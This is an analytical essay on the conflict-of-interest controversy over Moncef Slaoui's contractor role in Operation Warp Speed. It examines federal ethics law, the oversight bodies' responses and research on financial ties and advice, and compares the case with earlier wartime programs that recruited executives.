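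The contract doesn't settle the question either. Craig Holman of Public Citizen complained in an NPR broadcast, transcribed by GPB, that it didn't explain what Slaoui was doing. Franklin Turner, the contracts lawyer who thought the terms were standard, agreed that the description of the work was short but found this "not entirely atypical" for such an expert on such a tight schedule. But Turner was judging the document "on its own". The critics' main complaint was about the job Slaoui was doing, and an ordinary consulting agreement can cover someone who is working as an official.

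Slaoui's work directly served HHS's mission, and civil servants at NIH and elsewhere did comparable work. Both facts suggest that his contract fell under the ban on personal services contracts. However, the key question is whether the government continuously supervised him, and his demand for "no interference" could, oddly, support the argument that it did not. KFF Health News reported that his contract was due to end in March 2021, so HHS may also have needed him too briefly for the length of the need to count against it.

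HHS needed Slaoui to be neither closely supervised nor in charge. Close supervision would have made his contract look more like a disguised job, but independence made him look more like an official making policy. A specialist who writes reports can meet both conditions, but it is harder to believe that the co-leader of a program that spent billions of dollars did.

A breach of the procurement rules would not automatically have made Slaoui an employee under section 208. HHS could have fixed the breach by narrowing his duties, ending the contract or appointing him properly.

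### The inspector general's two letters

Robert DeConti, the assistant inspector general for legal affairs at HHS, answered the first complaint on July 13. According to Holman and Jorge, he wrote that Slaoui was likely to serve more than 130 calendar days and so would not qualify as a special government employee. The Hill's *Trump vaccine czar will not be required to disclose pharma ties* quotes his conclusion that the office was "not in a position to determine that the Department's decision was unreasonable".

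DeConti was probably right that Slaoui could not be a special government employee, although the length of the program does not prove it. A part-time adviser can stay under the 130-day limit for a whole year, but Slaoui's job does not look part-time. Someone who started on May 18 and worked every weekday would have reached 130 days on November 13, before the program's January target for having a vaccine ready.

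But this does not support treating Slaoui as a contractor. The 130-day limit separates special government employees from regular ones and does not determine whether someone is an employee. The Department of Justice applied it this way in an opinion about a man who wanted to keep working for an outside firm while serving in the government. It concluded that if officials expected the man to serve more than 130 days, he would be a regular employee, and his outside job would raise "probably insurmountable" problems.

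The same reasoning applies to Slaoui. The number of days he worked mattered only if he met the three-part test. In that case, his long service made him a regular employee, subject to stricter rules than the complainants had asked for.

In DeConti's defense, the complaint was mainly about special government employee status and mentioned regular employment only in passing. But his narrow answer was still unhelpful, because the obvious next question was whether Slaoui was a regular employee.

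News outlets reported the letter as a ruling that Slaoui could keep his investments. On July 31, DeConti wrote again to "clarify" it, citing the *Washington Post*'s coverage. According to Holman and Jorge, he said his office had no authority to reclassify appointees. Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest* quotes his advice to send complaints about Slaoui's status to HHS's human resources office or the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service. He directed complaints about Slaoui's investments to HHS's ethics division or the Office of Government Ethics.

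So the inspector general had neither approved the investments nor decided whether Slaoui was an employee. Holman dismissed the second letter as "shuffling paperwork around". DeConti may have been correct that his office couldn't change anyone's status, but the HHS inspector general is responsible for referring possible violations of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws to the Justice Department, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2020). To decide whether to refer Slaoui's case, the inspector general would have needed a view on whether he was an employee.

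### Who could have ruled?

The two groups followed DeConti's advice in August. They sent the agencies Public Citizen's *Complaint to HHS and OPM* and sent a second request to both agencies' inspectors general. This time they asked whether Slaoui was a regular employee, and they added the other three advisers HHS had hired through Advanced Decision Vectors.

On October 29, Warren and Representative Katie Porter sent a letter asking the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to review Slaoui's contract and his possible misclassification as a contractor (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). They requested a reply by November 19. The inspector general's office declined to comment, according to Government Executive's *Democrats Ask Watchdog to Review Hiring of ‘Operation Warp Speed’ Chief Scientist* (2020). It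 may not have been the right office to ask, since NIH had awarded the contract.

None of these bodies appears to have published a ruling on whether Slaoui was an employee.

| Body | What it could have done | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| HHS leadership and human resources | Appoint him as an employee | Kept him as a contractor |
| HHS ethics division | Review his investments and status | Cleared the terms, apparently taking contractor status as given |
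| HHS inspector general | Investigate, and refer possible crimes to the Justice Department | Declined to call HHS's choice unreasonable, then said it could not reclassify him |
| Office of Personnel Management | Consider whether HHS had misclassified him | No public ruling |
| Office of Government Ethics | Advise HHS on the ethics rules | No public ruling |
| General Services Administration inspector general | Review the contracting process, if it had jurisdiction | Declined to comment |
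| House Select Subcommittee | Demand documents and publicize the problem | Released some records but could not change his status |
| Justice Department | Issue a legal opinion or bring a case | No public opinion or case |

The Office of Government Ethics published a review of HHS's ethics program on September 29, during the dispute. The review was largely favorable, and HHS's top ethics official welcomed its "overall stellar findings". But it covered 2019, before Slaoui arrived, so it does not show that his arrangement was proper.

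The Justice Department was best placed to settle the legal question. Its Office of Legal Counsel had written the opinions that both sides would have relied on, and only the department can bring a case under section 208. But the office usually gives an opinion only when someone in the executive branch asks for one, and HHS had little reason to request an opinion that might find its chief adviser's shareholding illegal. Holman and Jorge could complain, but they could not enforce section 208 in court. The question was still open when Slaoui left in early 2021.

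### What would a lawful appointment have looked like?

HHS could have hired Slaoui as an employee without making him sell his GlaxoSmithKline shares, provided that someone was willing to sign an ethics waiver. The process would have been roughly this:

1. HHS appoints him as a regular employee, because it expects him to work more than 130 days.
2. He leaves his conflicting board seats, sells his Moderna and Lonza securities, and files a public financial report within 30 days of starting.
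3. HHS consults the Office of Government Ethics, and Azar signs a waiver that describes the GlaxoSmithKline shares and the work Slaoui may do despite them.
4. HHS posts the waiver online instead of waiting for someone to request it.

Until Azar signed, Slaoui would have had to stay out of any matter that affected the shares.

HHS could have made Slaoui a special government employee only if it honestly expected him to work 130 days or fewer. The Office of Government Ethics tells agencies to make this estimate in advance, and a good-faith estimate holds for the year even if the person ends up working longer. HHS could therefore have kept him on if the job unexpectedly took more than 130 days.

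This route would not have kept his finances private. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special waiver of public reporting requirements*, the ethics office may excuse some special government employees from public reporting in unusual circumstances. One condition is that their outside interests are unlikely to create a conflict, and Slaoui could hardly have met it.

Turner's view that contracting was quicker than the ethics process for employees is plausible. HHS normally reviews the finances of people who must file public financial disclosures before it appoints them, and Slaoui started only 12 days after Azar's offer. But contracting probably saved only weeks. His public disclosure would not have been due until the middle of June, and the Office of Government Ethics counted 32 full-time staff in HHS's ethics division that August. Even if Slaoui began as a contractor in May to save time,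 that doesn't explain why he was still one in December.

On a July 31 HHS podcast quoted by Warren and colleagues, Slaoui said that attacks on his ethics were distracting him and his teams and reducing the chances of success. A public waiver would have answered many of the questions that he and HHS then spent five months fielding, though it would not have silenced his critics.

### Could $10 million have met the waiver test?

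Azar would have had to find that the shares were not large enough to seem likely to compromise Slaoui's work. A government decision could have changed their value by much less than the full $10 million, though that total sounds far too large for such a finding.

GlaxoSmithKline was worth very roughly $100 billion in mid-2020, so Slaoui owned about one part in 10,000 of it. In July the government agreed to pay GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for their vaccine. If GlaxoSmithKline had received all of this money and kept it all as profit, Slaoui's share would have been $210,000, or about 2% of his holding. If it had received half and made a 20% profit, his share would have been $21,000. That is not a big incentive for someone with his wealth.

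Beyond the contract, a successful vaccine could bring in sales around the world and improve investors' opinion of the whole company. If the shares rose by 5%, Slaoui would gain $500,000. Federal regulations also direct agencies to consider factors such as the size of the holding relative to the person's other assets, how much discretion the job carries and how sensitive the work is. All three would have counted against Slaoui, because he called the shares his retirement, he was the program's top scientist, and few government decisions in 2020 were more sensitive than the choice of vaccines. The strongest factor in his favor was his rare experience.

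A waiver for everything would have been unusual and hard to defend. The Office of Government Ethics found that HHS's ethics division issued no section 208 waivers to regular employees in 2019. The department did routinely issue them to special government employees, who can qualify under the looser test if they sit on advisory committees.

A narrower waiver would have had a better chance. Azar could have let Slaoui work on the program's overall design and on other companies' vaccines, while another scientist advised the board on the Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline candidate. Warp Speed was backing several vaccines, so it did not need one person to choose among them. The separation would have been imperfect, because money or factory space for Moderna could still affect GlaxoSmithKline's prospects. Azar would have had to argue that these indirect effects were small compared with Slaoui's holding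 and the country's need for his help. That argument seems defensible, though the ethics office might have disagreed.

Selling his shares would also have been less painful for Slaoui as a regular employee, because he could have asked for permission to defer capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. Contractors and special government employees can't defer the tax this way. The new investments would probably have paid less than GlaxoSmithKline's dividend, but they would have been a safer retirement fund than $10 million in one company.

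The contract let HHS use Slaoui's services without Azar having to put his name to any finding about the shares.

### The CORE Act

Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal also introduced the Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics (CORE) Act, a bill on conflicts of interest in the pandemic response. According to Warren's office, it would have required advisers such as Slaoui to file public reports on their financial interests.

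The bill would have closed the disclosure gap without anyone having to decide whether an adviser was an employee. A reporting duty alone would not have made Slaoui sell anything or stay out of decisions about GlaxoSmithKline, but it would have made those decisions easier to check. The bill died without passing when the congressional term ended in January 2021.

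## Did financial interests change decisions or public trust?

Slaoui's shares in GlaxoSmithKline gave him a reason to favor the company, but owning them doesn't show that he did. The obvious way to check is to compare how much money Operation Warp Speed committed to each vaccine.

### What the program bought

Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary at HHS, and Peter Marks, who ran vaccine regulation at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), planned the program in April 2020, before Slaoui arrived. Their proposal to Azar covered how to screen vaccine candidates. The program expected some candidates to fail, so it would back several at once and pay companies to make doses before the trials ended.

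The board that decided which candidates to fund included Azar, Defense Secretary Mark Esper, Jared Kushner, and Adam Boehler, none of whom was a vaccine scientist. Anthony Fauci and NIH director Francis Collins advised the board and could challenge Slaoui's views, but they had no vote.

The six main candidates came from three technologies, with two candidates from each:

| Vaccine | Technology | US commitment by mid-August 2020 | Doses | Cost per dose | First US authorization |
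|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | 100 million | $25 | December 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 100 million | $20 | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 100 million | $15 | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | $4 | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | $16 | July 2022 |
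| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | $21 | None |

The cost per dose is only a rough guide, because the commitments paid for different things. Pfizer took no US money for development, so its order covered finished doses, while several other commitments also covered trials or factories.

HHS announced the Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline award on July 31. The campaign group Accountable.US objected in *Biggest Federal Vaccine Investment To Date* (2020) that the program's largest investment so far had gone to Slaoui's former company. On August 11, a new contract brought Moderna's total to $2.48 billion.

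The award does not look unusual compared with the others. It made up about 19% of the $10.8 billion in the table, close to the 17% each vaccine would have received in an equal split, and its cost per dose fell between Moderna's and Novavax's. HHS had been working with Sanofi on a coronavirus vaccine since February, three months before it hired Slaoui. Sanofi also led the project and expected to receive most of the money.

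All of this is consistent with either an honest decision or a slightly biased one. If an adviser without a conflict would have recommended $1.8 billion, nobody could detect the extra $300 million from these figures.

On December 11, 2020, Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline delayed their vaccine until late 2021 because it had produced too weak an immune response in older people. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine the same day and Moderna's a week later. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had delivered 63.7 million doses. The Sanofi-GlaxoSmithKline vaccine never got US authorization, and the European Union did not approve a later version, as a booster, until November 2022.

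This is not good evidence of favoritism either. By July 2020, Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline both sold protein vaccines, while nobody had brought an mRNA vaccine to market. A neutral scientist could easily have thought the two companies' joint candidate more likely to succeed than Moderna's.

### Who looked for favoritism?

The HHS inspector general addressed Slaoui's employment status, and the House subcommittee focused mostly on his contract and disclosures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, conducted the broadest review. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Clyburn and Foster Urge HHS and DOD to Comply with GAO Oversight* (2020), the GAO agreed in July to review Warp Speed continuously and report in writing every three months.

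Clyburn and his colleague Bill Foster said the review was meant to help the program reach its goals and to keep Congress and the public informed. Auditors with that aim might come across favoritism, but testing for it properly would require separate work. They would need to have scientists without conflicts of interest assess the same candidates from the same data, and compare the results with what Slaoui's team recommended. They would also need to know what Slaoui told the board about GlaxoSmithKline and its rivals.

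None of the three inquiries appears to have done this. That nobody has found favoritism is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, admits in *HHS, Inc* that it is usually hard to establish whether industry ties directly influenced a government decision. The group describes several HHS officials whose former clients won large contracts. Kadlec, for example, had consulted for Emergent BioSolutions, which in 2020 received a $628 million contract to manufacture coronavirus vaccines. But an official's former clients are often the companies with the most relevant experience, so they may win contracts without any favoritism.

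### The case for accepting the conflict

Azar called Slaoui "arguably the world's most experienced and successful vaccine developer". Azar had hired him, so this is hardly an independent view, but Slaoui's record at GlaxoSmithKline supports it. Few people outside industry had comparable experience. Later accounts often credit Slaoui with assembling the mix of technologies, although Kadlec and Marks had already planned to back several candidates.

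Speed was also valuable, because COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. Suppose a less experienced leader would have delayed the vaccines by a week, causing extra deaths equal to 5% of one week's total, or about 1,000 people. At $10 million per death prevented, roughly the value that federal agencies used, the delay would have cost $10 billion, almost five times the Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline award. The week and the 5% are guesses, but they illustrate how an expert adviser could be worth having even if his bias wasted a large contract.

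But the same arithmetic also makes bias more harmful. If Slaoui had delayed a better vaccine by a week to help GlaxoSmithKline, the harm would have been just as great.

It is unclear whether HHS could have found someone equally good without a conflict. The other reported candidates also came from industry. Elias Zerhouni had led research at Sanofi after running NIH, and Arthur Levinson was a former chief executive of Genentech. Marks could not hold drug-company shares as an FDA official, but he had never run a large company's vaccine business, and he returned to his regulatory work in May.

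Many vaccine experts have no personal financial conflicts. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, and her colleagues studied the vaccine advisory committees of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2000 to 2024. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* reports that since 2016, an average of 1.9% of the FDA committee's members and 6.2% of the CDC committee's have reported a conflict at any given meeting. Fewer than 1% of those conflicts involved personal income from vaccine makers, including stock. But these committees review products and do not need people who can run factories, so HHS was probably choosing from a much smaller group.

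The argument from expertise also depends on whether Slaoui would have turned down the job. If he meant it when he said he would not sell his holdings, HHS had to choose between a conflicted expert and a less experienced one, and it could reasonably have chosen Slaoui. If he was bluffing, HHS accepted the conflict unnecessarily. Even if he was not bluffing, HHS could have published his holdings and had someone else advise on GlaxoSmithKline.

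### The case against

Warp Speed's success does not show that the conflict of interest was harmless, because a program that backs six vaccines can succeed even if its top scientist is badly wrong about one or two of them.

Slaoui also had less to do with the first two vaccines than the program's reputation suggests. Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without US development money. Pfizer's head of vaccine research said they "were never part of the Warp Speed", although a spokeswoman said the next day that the company was part of it as a supplier. Moderna had received its first $483 million a month before Slaoui started. The program later paid for much of Moderna's expansion, so he may deserve some credit for that vaccine, but it is hard to judge his decisions by the success of either one.

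Bias could also have affected choices that got less attention than the big vaccine awards, such as how to divide money between vaccines and treatments. By October 2020, Warp Speed had spent almost $10 billion on six vaccines and less than $1 billion on three antibody treatments. That split may well have been right, but someone who had spent his career on vaccines might overrate them regardless of what shares he owned.

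POGO also questions Slaoui's loyalty to his old company, GlaxoSmithKline. A Senate investigation found that the company had suppressed evidence that its diabetes drug Avandia could cause heart attacks. Slaoui helped the company try to rebut a critical 2007 study of the drug. GlaxoSmithKline disputes the Senate's findings and says it acted responsibly. In the one email from Slaoui that POGO quotes, he only passes on a criticism from the FDA, which is thin evidence of bad faith. But he had defended a GlaxoSmithKline product in a dispute about its safety, so it was reasonable to want someone else to judge the company's vaccine.

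Eli Zupnick, a spokesman for the campaign behind Accountable.US's statement, argued that people should not have to wonder whether awards served officials' personal holdings, an objection that holds even if every award was correct.

On the public evidence, major favoritism toward GlaxoSmithKline seems unlikely. Slight favoritism is entirely possible, but it could not be detected from a single case with six awards.

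### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Researchers can detect smaller effects by looking at thousands of decisions. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about a new drug, such as whether to approve it. Kanter, then publishing as Genevieve Pham-Kanter, studied 15,739 of these votes in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). The votes were cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had reported financial ties with those who had not.

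Her results depended heavily on the type of tie:

- Members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it (p = 0.03).
- Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = 0.48).
- Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005).

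Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote, so these ratios can make differences in probability sound larger than they are. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports the probabilities. The chance of a vote for the sponsor was 52% overall, 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

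Committee members with an ownership stake only in the sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favor, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (*The Milbank Quarterly*, 2014). Kanter later said at a conference covered by AJMC that an advisory role or "some kind of financial or ownership stake" raised the chance of a favorable vote from 50% to 85%. The paper's abstract reports a large effect only for advisory board members, so it would be risky to apply the 85% figure to shareholders like Slaoui.

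The results imply that selling his Moderna shares could have left his incentives more lopsided, because he gave up one of two competing stakes. Before May 20, he had stakes in both GlaxoSmithKline and Moderna, the kind of mixed tie that showed no clear effect. After the sale, GlaxoSmithKline was the only vaccine developer in the program in which he was known to own shares. HHS was still right to want the sale, because it removed a large and direct interest.

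These results do not prove that money changed votes, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drugs and would vote for them even without the tie. Pham-Kanter used statistical controls, but she could not randomly assign experts to companies. She also looked at several kinds of tie, which raises the chance that some would reach p = 0.03 by luck.

Other studies have found weaker evidence that conflicts are linked to votes. In testimony published by CSPI (2024), the consumer group he runs, former FDA official Peter Lurie said his 2006 study found a "small" relationship for certain conflicts. A 2009 study for the FDA and an earlier, smaller one found no statistically significant relationship, according to The Milbank Quarterly. Pham-Kanter may have found one because her dataset was larger.

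*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) most directly challenges the idea that financial interests change decisions. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, it found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their conflicts did.

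Cooper and Riskind also studied what happened after Congress effectively excluded conflicted members. The average expertise of the committees fell sharply, and members voted for approval more often, which was not what Congress intended. This is probably the best general evidence for HHS's position that strict rules can deprive the government of expertise. However, it concerns rules that kept people out, so it doesn't show that experts do worse work after they sell their shares.

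A committee also limits the effect of each member's bias. About 13% of the members at a typical meeting had a reported conflict. Even if all of them were 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected share of yes votes would rise by only about 1.4 points. Slaoui, by contrast, advised on every candidate and had far more influence than a committee member with one vote. These studies make it plausible that a stake in one company could affect an expert's advice, but they cannot show that Slaoui's stake affected his.

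### Investors and Timothy Geithner

The committee studies also mostly cover decisions made in ordinary times. In *The value of connections in turbulent times* (2016), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues studied a government appointment made during an emergency.

On November 21, 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become Treasury Secretary. He was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and knew many bankers. Acemoglu and colleagues measured 603 financial companies' connections to him in three ways: meetings in his official diary, shared membership of boards and similar groups, and headquarters in New York City.

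They then calculated each company's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what its usual relationship with the market would predict. Connected companies gained about 6% more than similar unconnected ones after the first full trading day, and about 12% more after ten days. When Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened his confirmation in January, companies named in his diary fell behind the others by 7.9 percentage points in four days. The January results were much less consistent across the researchers' other methods.

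The government also rescued Citigroup, the company with the most connections to Geithner, on the weekend after the leak. To separate the two events, the researchers excluded Citigroup and the 10% of companies whose shares moved most closely with it. The effect remained, but in the working paper, *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2013), it rested on only 12 companies with diary connections and 8 with personal ones after the researchers added their controls.

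Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that investors expected corruption, because Geithner was a career public official who could already have taken a highly paid private job. They think investors expected him to take calls from people he knew and hire them, because officials in a crisis have more discretion and less time. He did hire people he knew, and almost all of his core team had worked on Wall Street.

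The study measures what investors expected, not what the Treasury did. In 2009 and 2010, connected companies were no more profitable or highly valued than unconnected ones. The researchers suggest that connections might have helped only if the crash had been deeper. Investors may also have been wrong.

Companies connected to four other Treasury Secretaries had no similar gain. Goldman Sachs shares fell when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, was nominated in 2006. Neither Paulson's case nor Geithner's closely matches that of Slaoui, who had an industry career and was appointed during an emergency. Paulson came straight from industry but was nominated when markets were calm, while Geithner was nominated during a crisis but had no industry career.

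If personal connections matter most in emergencies, Slaoui's ties to GlaxoSmithKline's executives may have mattered as much as his shares, and selling the shares would not have ended those ties.

### Does disclosure help?

Critics of Slaoui's contract wanted him to publish his financial interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict can make an adviser's advice worse.

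Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, had to guess how much money was in each jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. The others, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The advisers gave each estimator a suggested value.

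Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers did too. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed *high*, and only one of those groups told estimators about this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average:

| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average exaggeration over adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
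| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel less guilty about biased advice once the other person has been warned, and may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. The researchers also concluded that people generally do not discount conflicted advice enough. They tested these explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

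Other experiments, however, found benefits from disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when their audience could punish bad advice, or when they had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying. Real experts can usually defend biased advice as an honest judgment, and often believe it themselves. The criticism is fair, although Cain was defending his own earlier findings. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect, and they also warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

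Slaoui's situation was closer to the cases Cain and Banker have in mind. Nobody could know in July 2020 which vaccine would work best, so he could have reasonably argued for almost any leading candidate. His confidence in his own integrity is also weak evidence that his judgment was unaffected. The New York Times describes a study of doctors who went on free trips to learn about new drugs. Most of those interviewed expected no effect on their prescribing, but prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled.

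The coin-jar results are still weak evidence against public financial reports, because the disclosure reached only the estimator, who had no other adviser to ask. A public report also reaches journalists, rival companies and ethics lawyers. Warp Speed's board could ask Fauci or Collins for a second opinion, and Slaoui had a reputation to lose.

Disclosure can also stop people from taking on conflicts. George Loewenstein, who helped run the original experiment, argues in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) that doctors will turn down small gifts that are not worth the embarrassment. Slaoui's behavior fits this only partly. He gave up his Moderna holdings within days of the first criticism but kept his GlaxoSmithKline shares through months of criticism.

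### Trust in the vaccines

Even if the conflict changed no decisions, it could have made people less willing to get vaccinated. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in November.

Most of the decline has better explanations than the dispute over Slaoui's shares, although the two coincided. In the September survey, about three-quarters of people thought the government was likely to approve a vaccine before fully knowing whether it was safe and effective. President Trump wanted a vaccine quickly, with an election coming in November. Nine drug companies were worried enough to promise publicly that they would seek approval only after showing their vaccines were safe and effective.

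The recovery in November also suggests that Slaoui's finances were not the main cause. He still had his job and his shares, and HHS had just released his contract. But by then the election was over, and Pfizer and Moderna had announced excellent trial results.

No published survey appears to have isolated the effect of Slaoui's conflict. Researchers could have done this by telling a random half of participants about his shares and then asking everyone whether they would get vaccinated. Without such a test, researchers cannot rule out that the conflict put off a small number of people, too few to be noticeable in the national figures.

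Experiments on other subjects suggest that conflicts of interest reduce trust once people know about them. Luigi Zingales and his colleagues asked economists and members of the US public how much they trusted economics papers with and without conflicts. Disclosed conflicts reduced trust by about 30% on average, according to Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter*. In the same research, people valued a conflicted paper at 61% of an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

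The effect on vaccination was probably much smaller than this. People deciding about a vaccine don't have to depend on one source, as readers of a paper depend on its authors. They can also rely on trial results, their own doctor and the FDA, which was separate from Warp Speed. Many people had probably never heard of Slaoui.

Lower trust does not always change what people do. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow a conflicted adviser's recommendation because refusing would look like an accusation. That pressure weakens when people can refuse privately, so it would matter more in a doctor's office than when someone is deciding whether to book a vaccination.

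Suspicion can also outlast the conflicts that caused it. The share of members with reported conflicts on the CDC's vaccine committee peaked at 43% in the 2000s and had been low for years when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed the whole committee in 2025, saying this was necessary to rid it of industry influence. Kanter, whose figures the USC Schaeffer Center published two months later, said it was "not obvious" that such committees still had a problem.

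## How did earlier emergency programs handle executives' interests?

Governments recruited executives for emergencies long before Slaoui, and each time had to decide who would pay them and which financial interests they could keep.

### The dollar-a-year men

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it had few officials who knew how to run factories or buy steel on a huge scale. It recruited executives and paid them a dollar a year, because federal law restricted unpaid work for the government. Their companies usually kept paying their salaries. Perhaps 1,000 people served on these terms, many of them at the War Industries Board, which negotiated prices and decided which factories got scarce materials.

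Bernard Baruch, the Wall Street speculator who ran the board, said he had sold his shares in companies that stood to profit from the war. Many of his recruits kept both their jobs and their shares, and some executives sat on committees that advised the government on what to buy from their own industries. In August 1917 Congress banned anyone who acted for the government, paid or unpaid, from helping to award a contract in which they had a financial interest. The law also required them to disclose the interest in writing before recommending such a contract. The ban covered advisers and agents as well as employees, so it didn't depend on employment status, which nobody settled in Slaoui's case. Congressional inquiries after the war focused on excess profits and wasteful contracts.

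The government revived the system in 1940. By January 1942 the Office of Production Management, which coordinated military production, had about 250 dollar-a-year men and more than 600 others who served without pay.

A Senate committee led by Harry Truman of Missouri spent much of the war investigating this work. Time estimated that its inquiries saved billions of dollars, partly by deterring waste. In its first annual report, in January 1942, the committee was more worried about the executives' outlook than about theft. Howe (1942), a socialist critic who thought only a workers' government could fix the problem, quotes the committee's argument that the men "subconsciously reflect" opinions they had formed as managers of large companies. These opinions concerned taxes, competition from the government, the financing of new factories, and how much profit war contracts should allow.

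Executives' interests mattered because many manufacturers feared that new factories would leave them with too much capacity after World War II. In 1941 the Truman Committee criticized the Office of Production Management for relying on Alcoa, which made nearly all of the country's aluminum, for assurances that supplies would be adequate. A serious shortage followed. Having executives sell their shares would have done little to reduce this kind of bias.

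Truman's committee wanted the government to hire people on government salaries. Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive who took charge of the new War Production Board that month, replied that he could not get enough experienced people that way, because many had mortgages and other commitments based on much larger salaries. The committee still disliked the arrangement but let Nelson keep it because it wanted one person to be clearly responsible for production.

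Nelson's main safeguard was a narrow recusal rule. Dollar-a-year men could not make decisions that directly affected their own companies, but they could work on their industries. An executive on leave from a refrigerator company could therefore influence how soon all refrigerator makers had to switch to making weapons.

Robert Guthrie, a War Production Board official who resigned in March 1942, complained about how dollar-a-year men had handled the conversion of factories that made durable consumer goods. The U.S. Senate (1942) published a report on his charges. A companion report covered the changes the board needed to make.

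It is hard to say how much the companies' interests delayed conversion. Some of the delay was the government's fault, because before Pearl Harbor the armed forces had ordered too little to keep many of these factories busy. The same system produced about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, but as with Warp Speed, overall success does not rule out bias.

### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act

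Congress wrote unpaid service into law again during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over industry for national defense. Section 710 of the act let the government employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay. It also let the President exempt them from the main conflict-of-interest laws, including the ban on outside salaries.

The executives stayed after the fighting stopped, and by 1955 many of them headed industry divisions at the Commerce Department while drawing salaries from companies in those industries. A House subcommittee led by Emanuel Celler investigated that year and found that the executives often shaped policy as well as giving technical advice.

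Congress tightened section 710 in August 1955, while the investigation was under way. Notes in the U.S. Code record new limits on unpaid appointments, along with a written certification, published statements and a survey of appointees. The main duties were:

- The head of the agency had to certify that the job needed outstanding ability and that the agency could not fill it with a full-time salaried person.
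- The agency had to publish the appointee's name, position and private employer in the Federal Register.
- The appointee had to publish a list of companies in which he was a director or had a financial interest, including any he had left or sold in the previous 60 days, and report changes every six months.
- The head of the Civil Service Commission had to survey the appointments at least every three months.

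The lists published in the Federal Register did not have to give the value of each holding, but a reader could have learned from one that Slaoui had interests in GlaxoSmithKline, Moderna and Lonza. In 2020, Congress and journalists took about four months to identify the same three companies.

A narrower exemption from the conflict-of-interest laws survived. An appointee could not negotiate a contract with his own employer or act on its applications for government help, and no company other than his employer could pay him for his service. President Eisenhower's order of November 1955, which the National Archives (1955) reproduces, let agency heads make these appointments but barred them from delegating the power, so a senior official had to take responsibility for each one.

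Much of this is still in section 710, as it appears in the current U.S. Code. Agencies must use full-time salaried staff "so far as possible" and appoint unpaid people to advisory posts. Unpaid appointees can fill other posts only when the job requires outstanding ability that the agency can't get from a full-time salaried person. On policy questions, they may only advise the salaried officials who decide.

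The exemption from the conflict laws, however, appears to no longer exist. The 1962 law that created section 208 ended older exemptions of this kind for executive-branch staff, so an unpaid appointee with a conflict would now need a waiver like anyone else. The modern ban on outside salaries does not cover people who serve without government pay, so an executive could stay on the company payroll, but section 208 would then cover the company's interests too.

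HHS might have been able to appoint Slaoui this way, since it held powers under the Act and used some of them for Warp Speed. Azar would have had to certify that HHS could not find a suitable salaried person, which is close to what HHS told Congress anyway. He would also have had to sign a waiver for Slaoui's GlaxoSmithKline shares.

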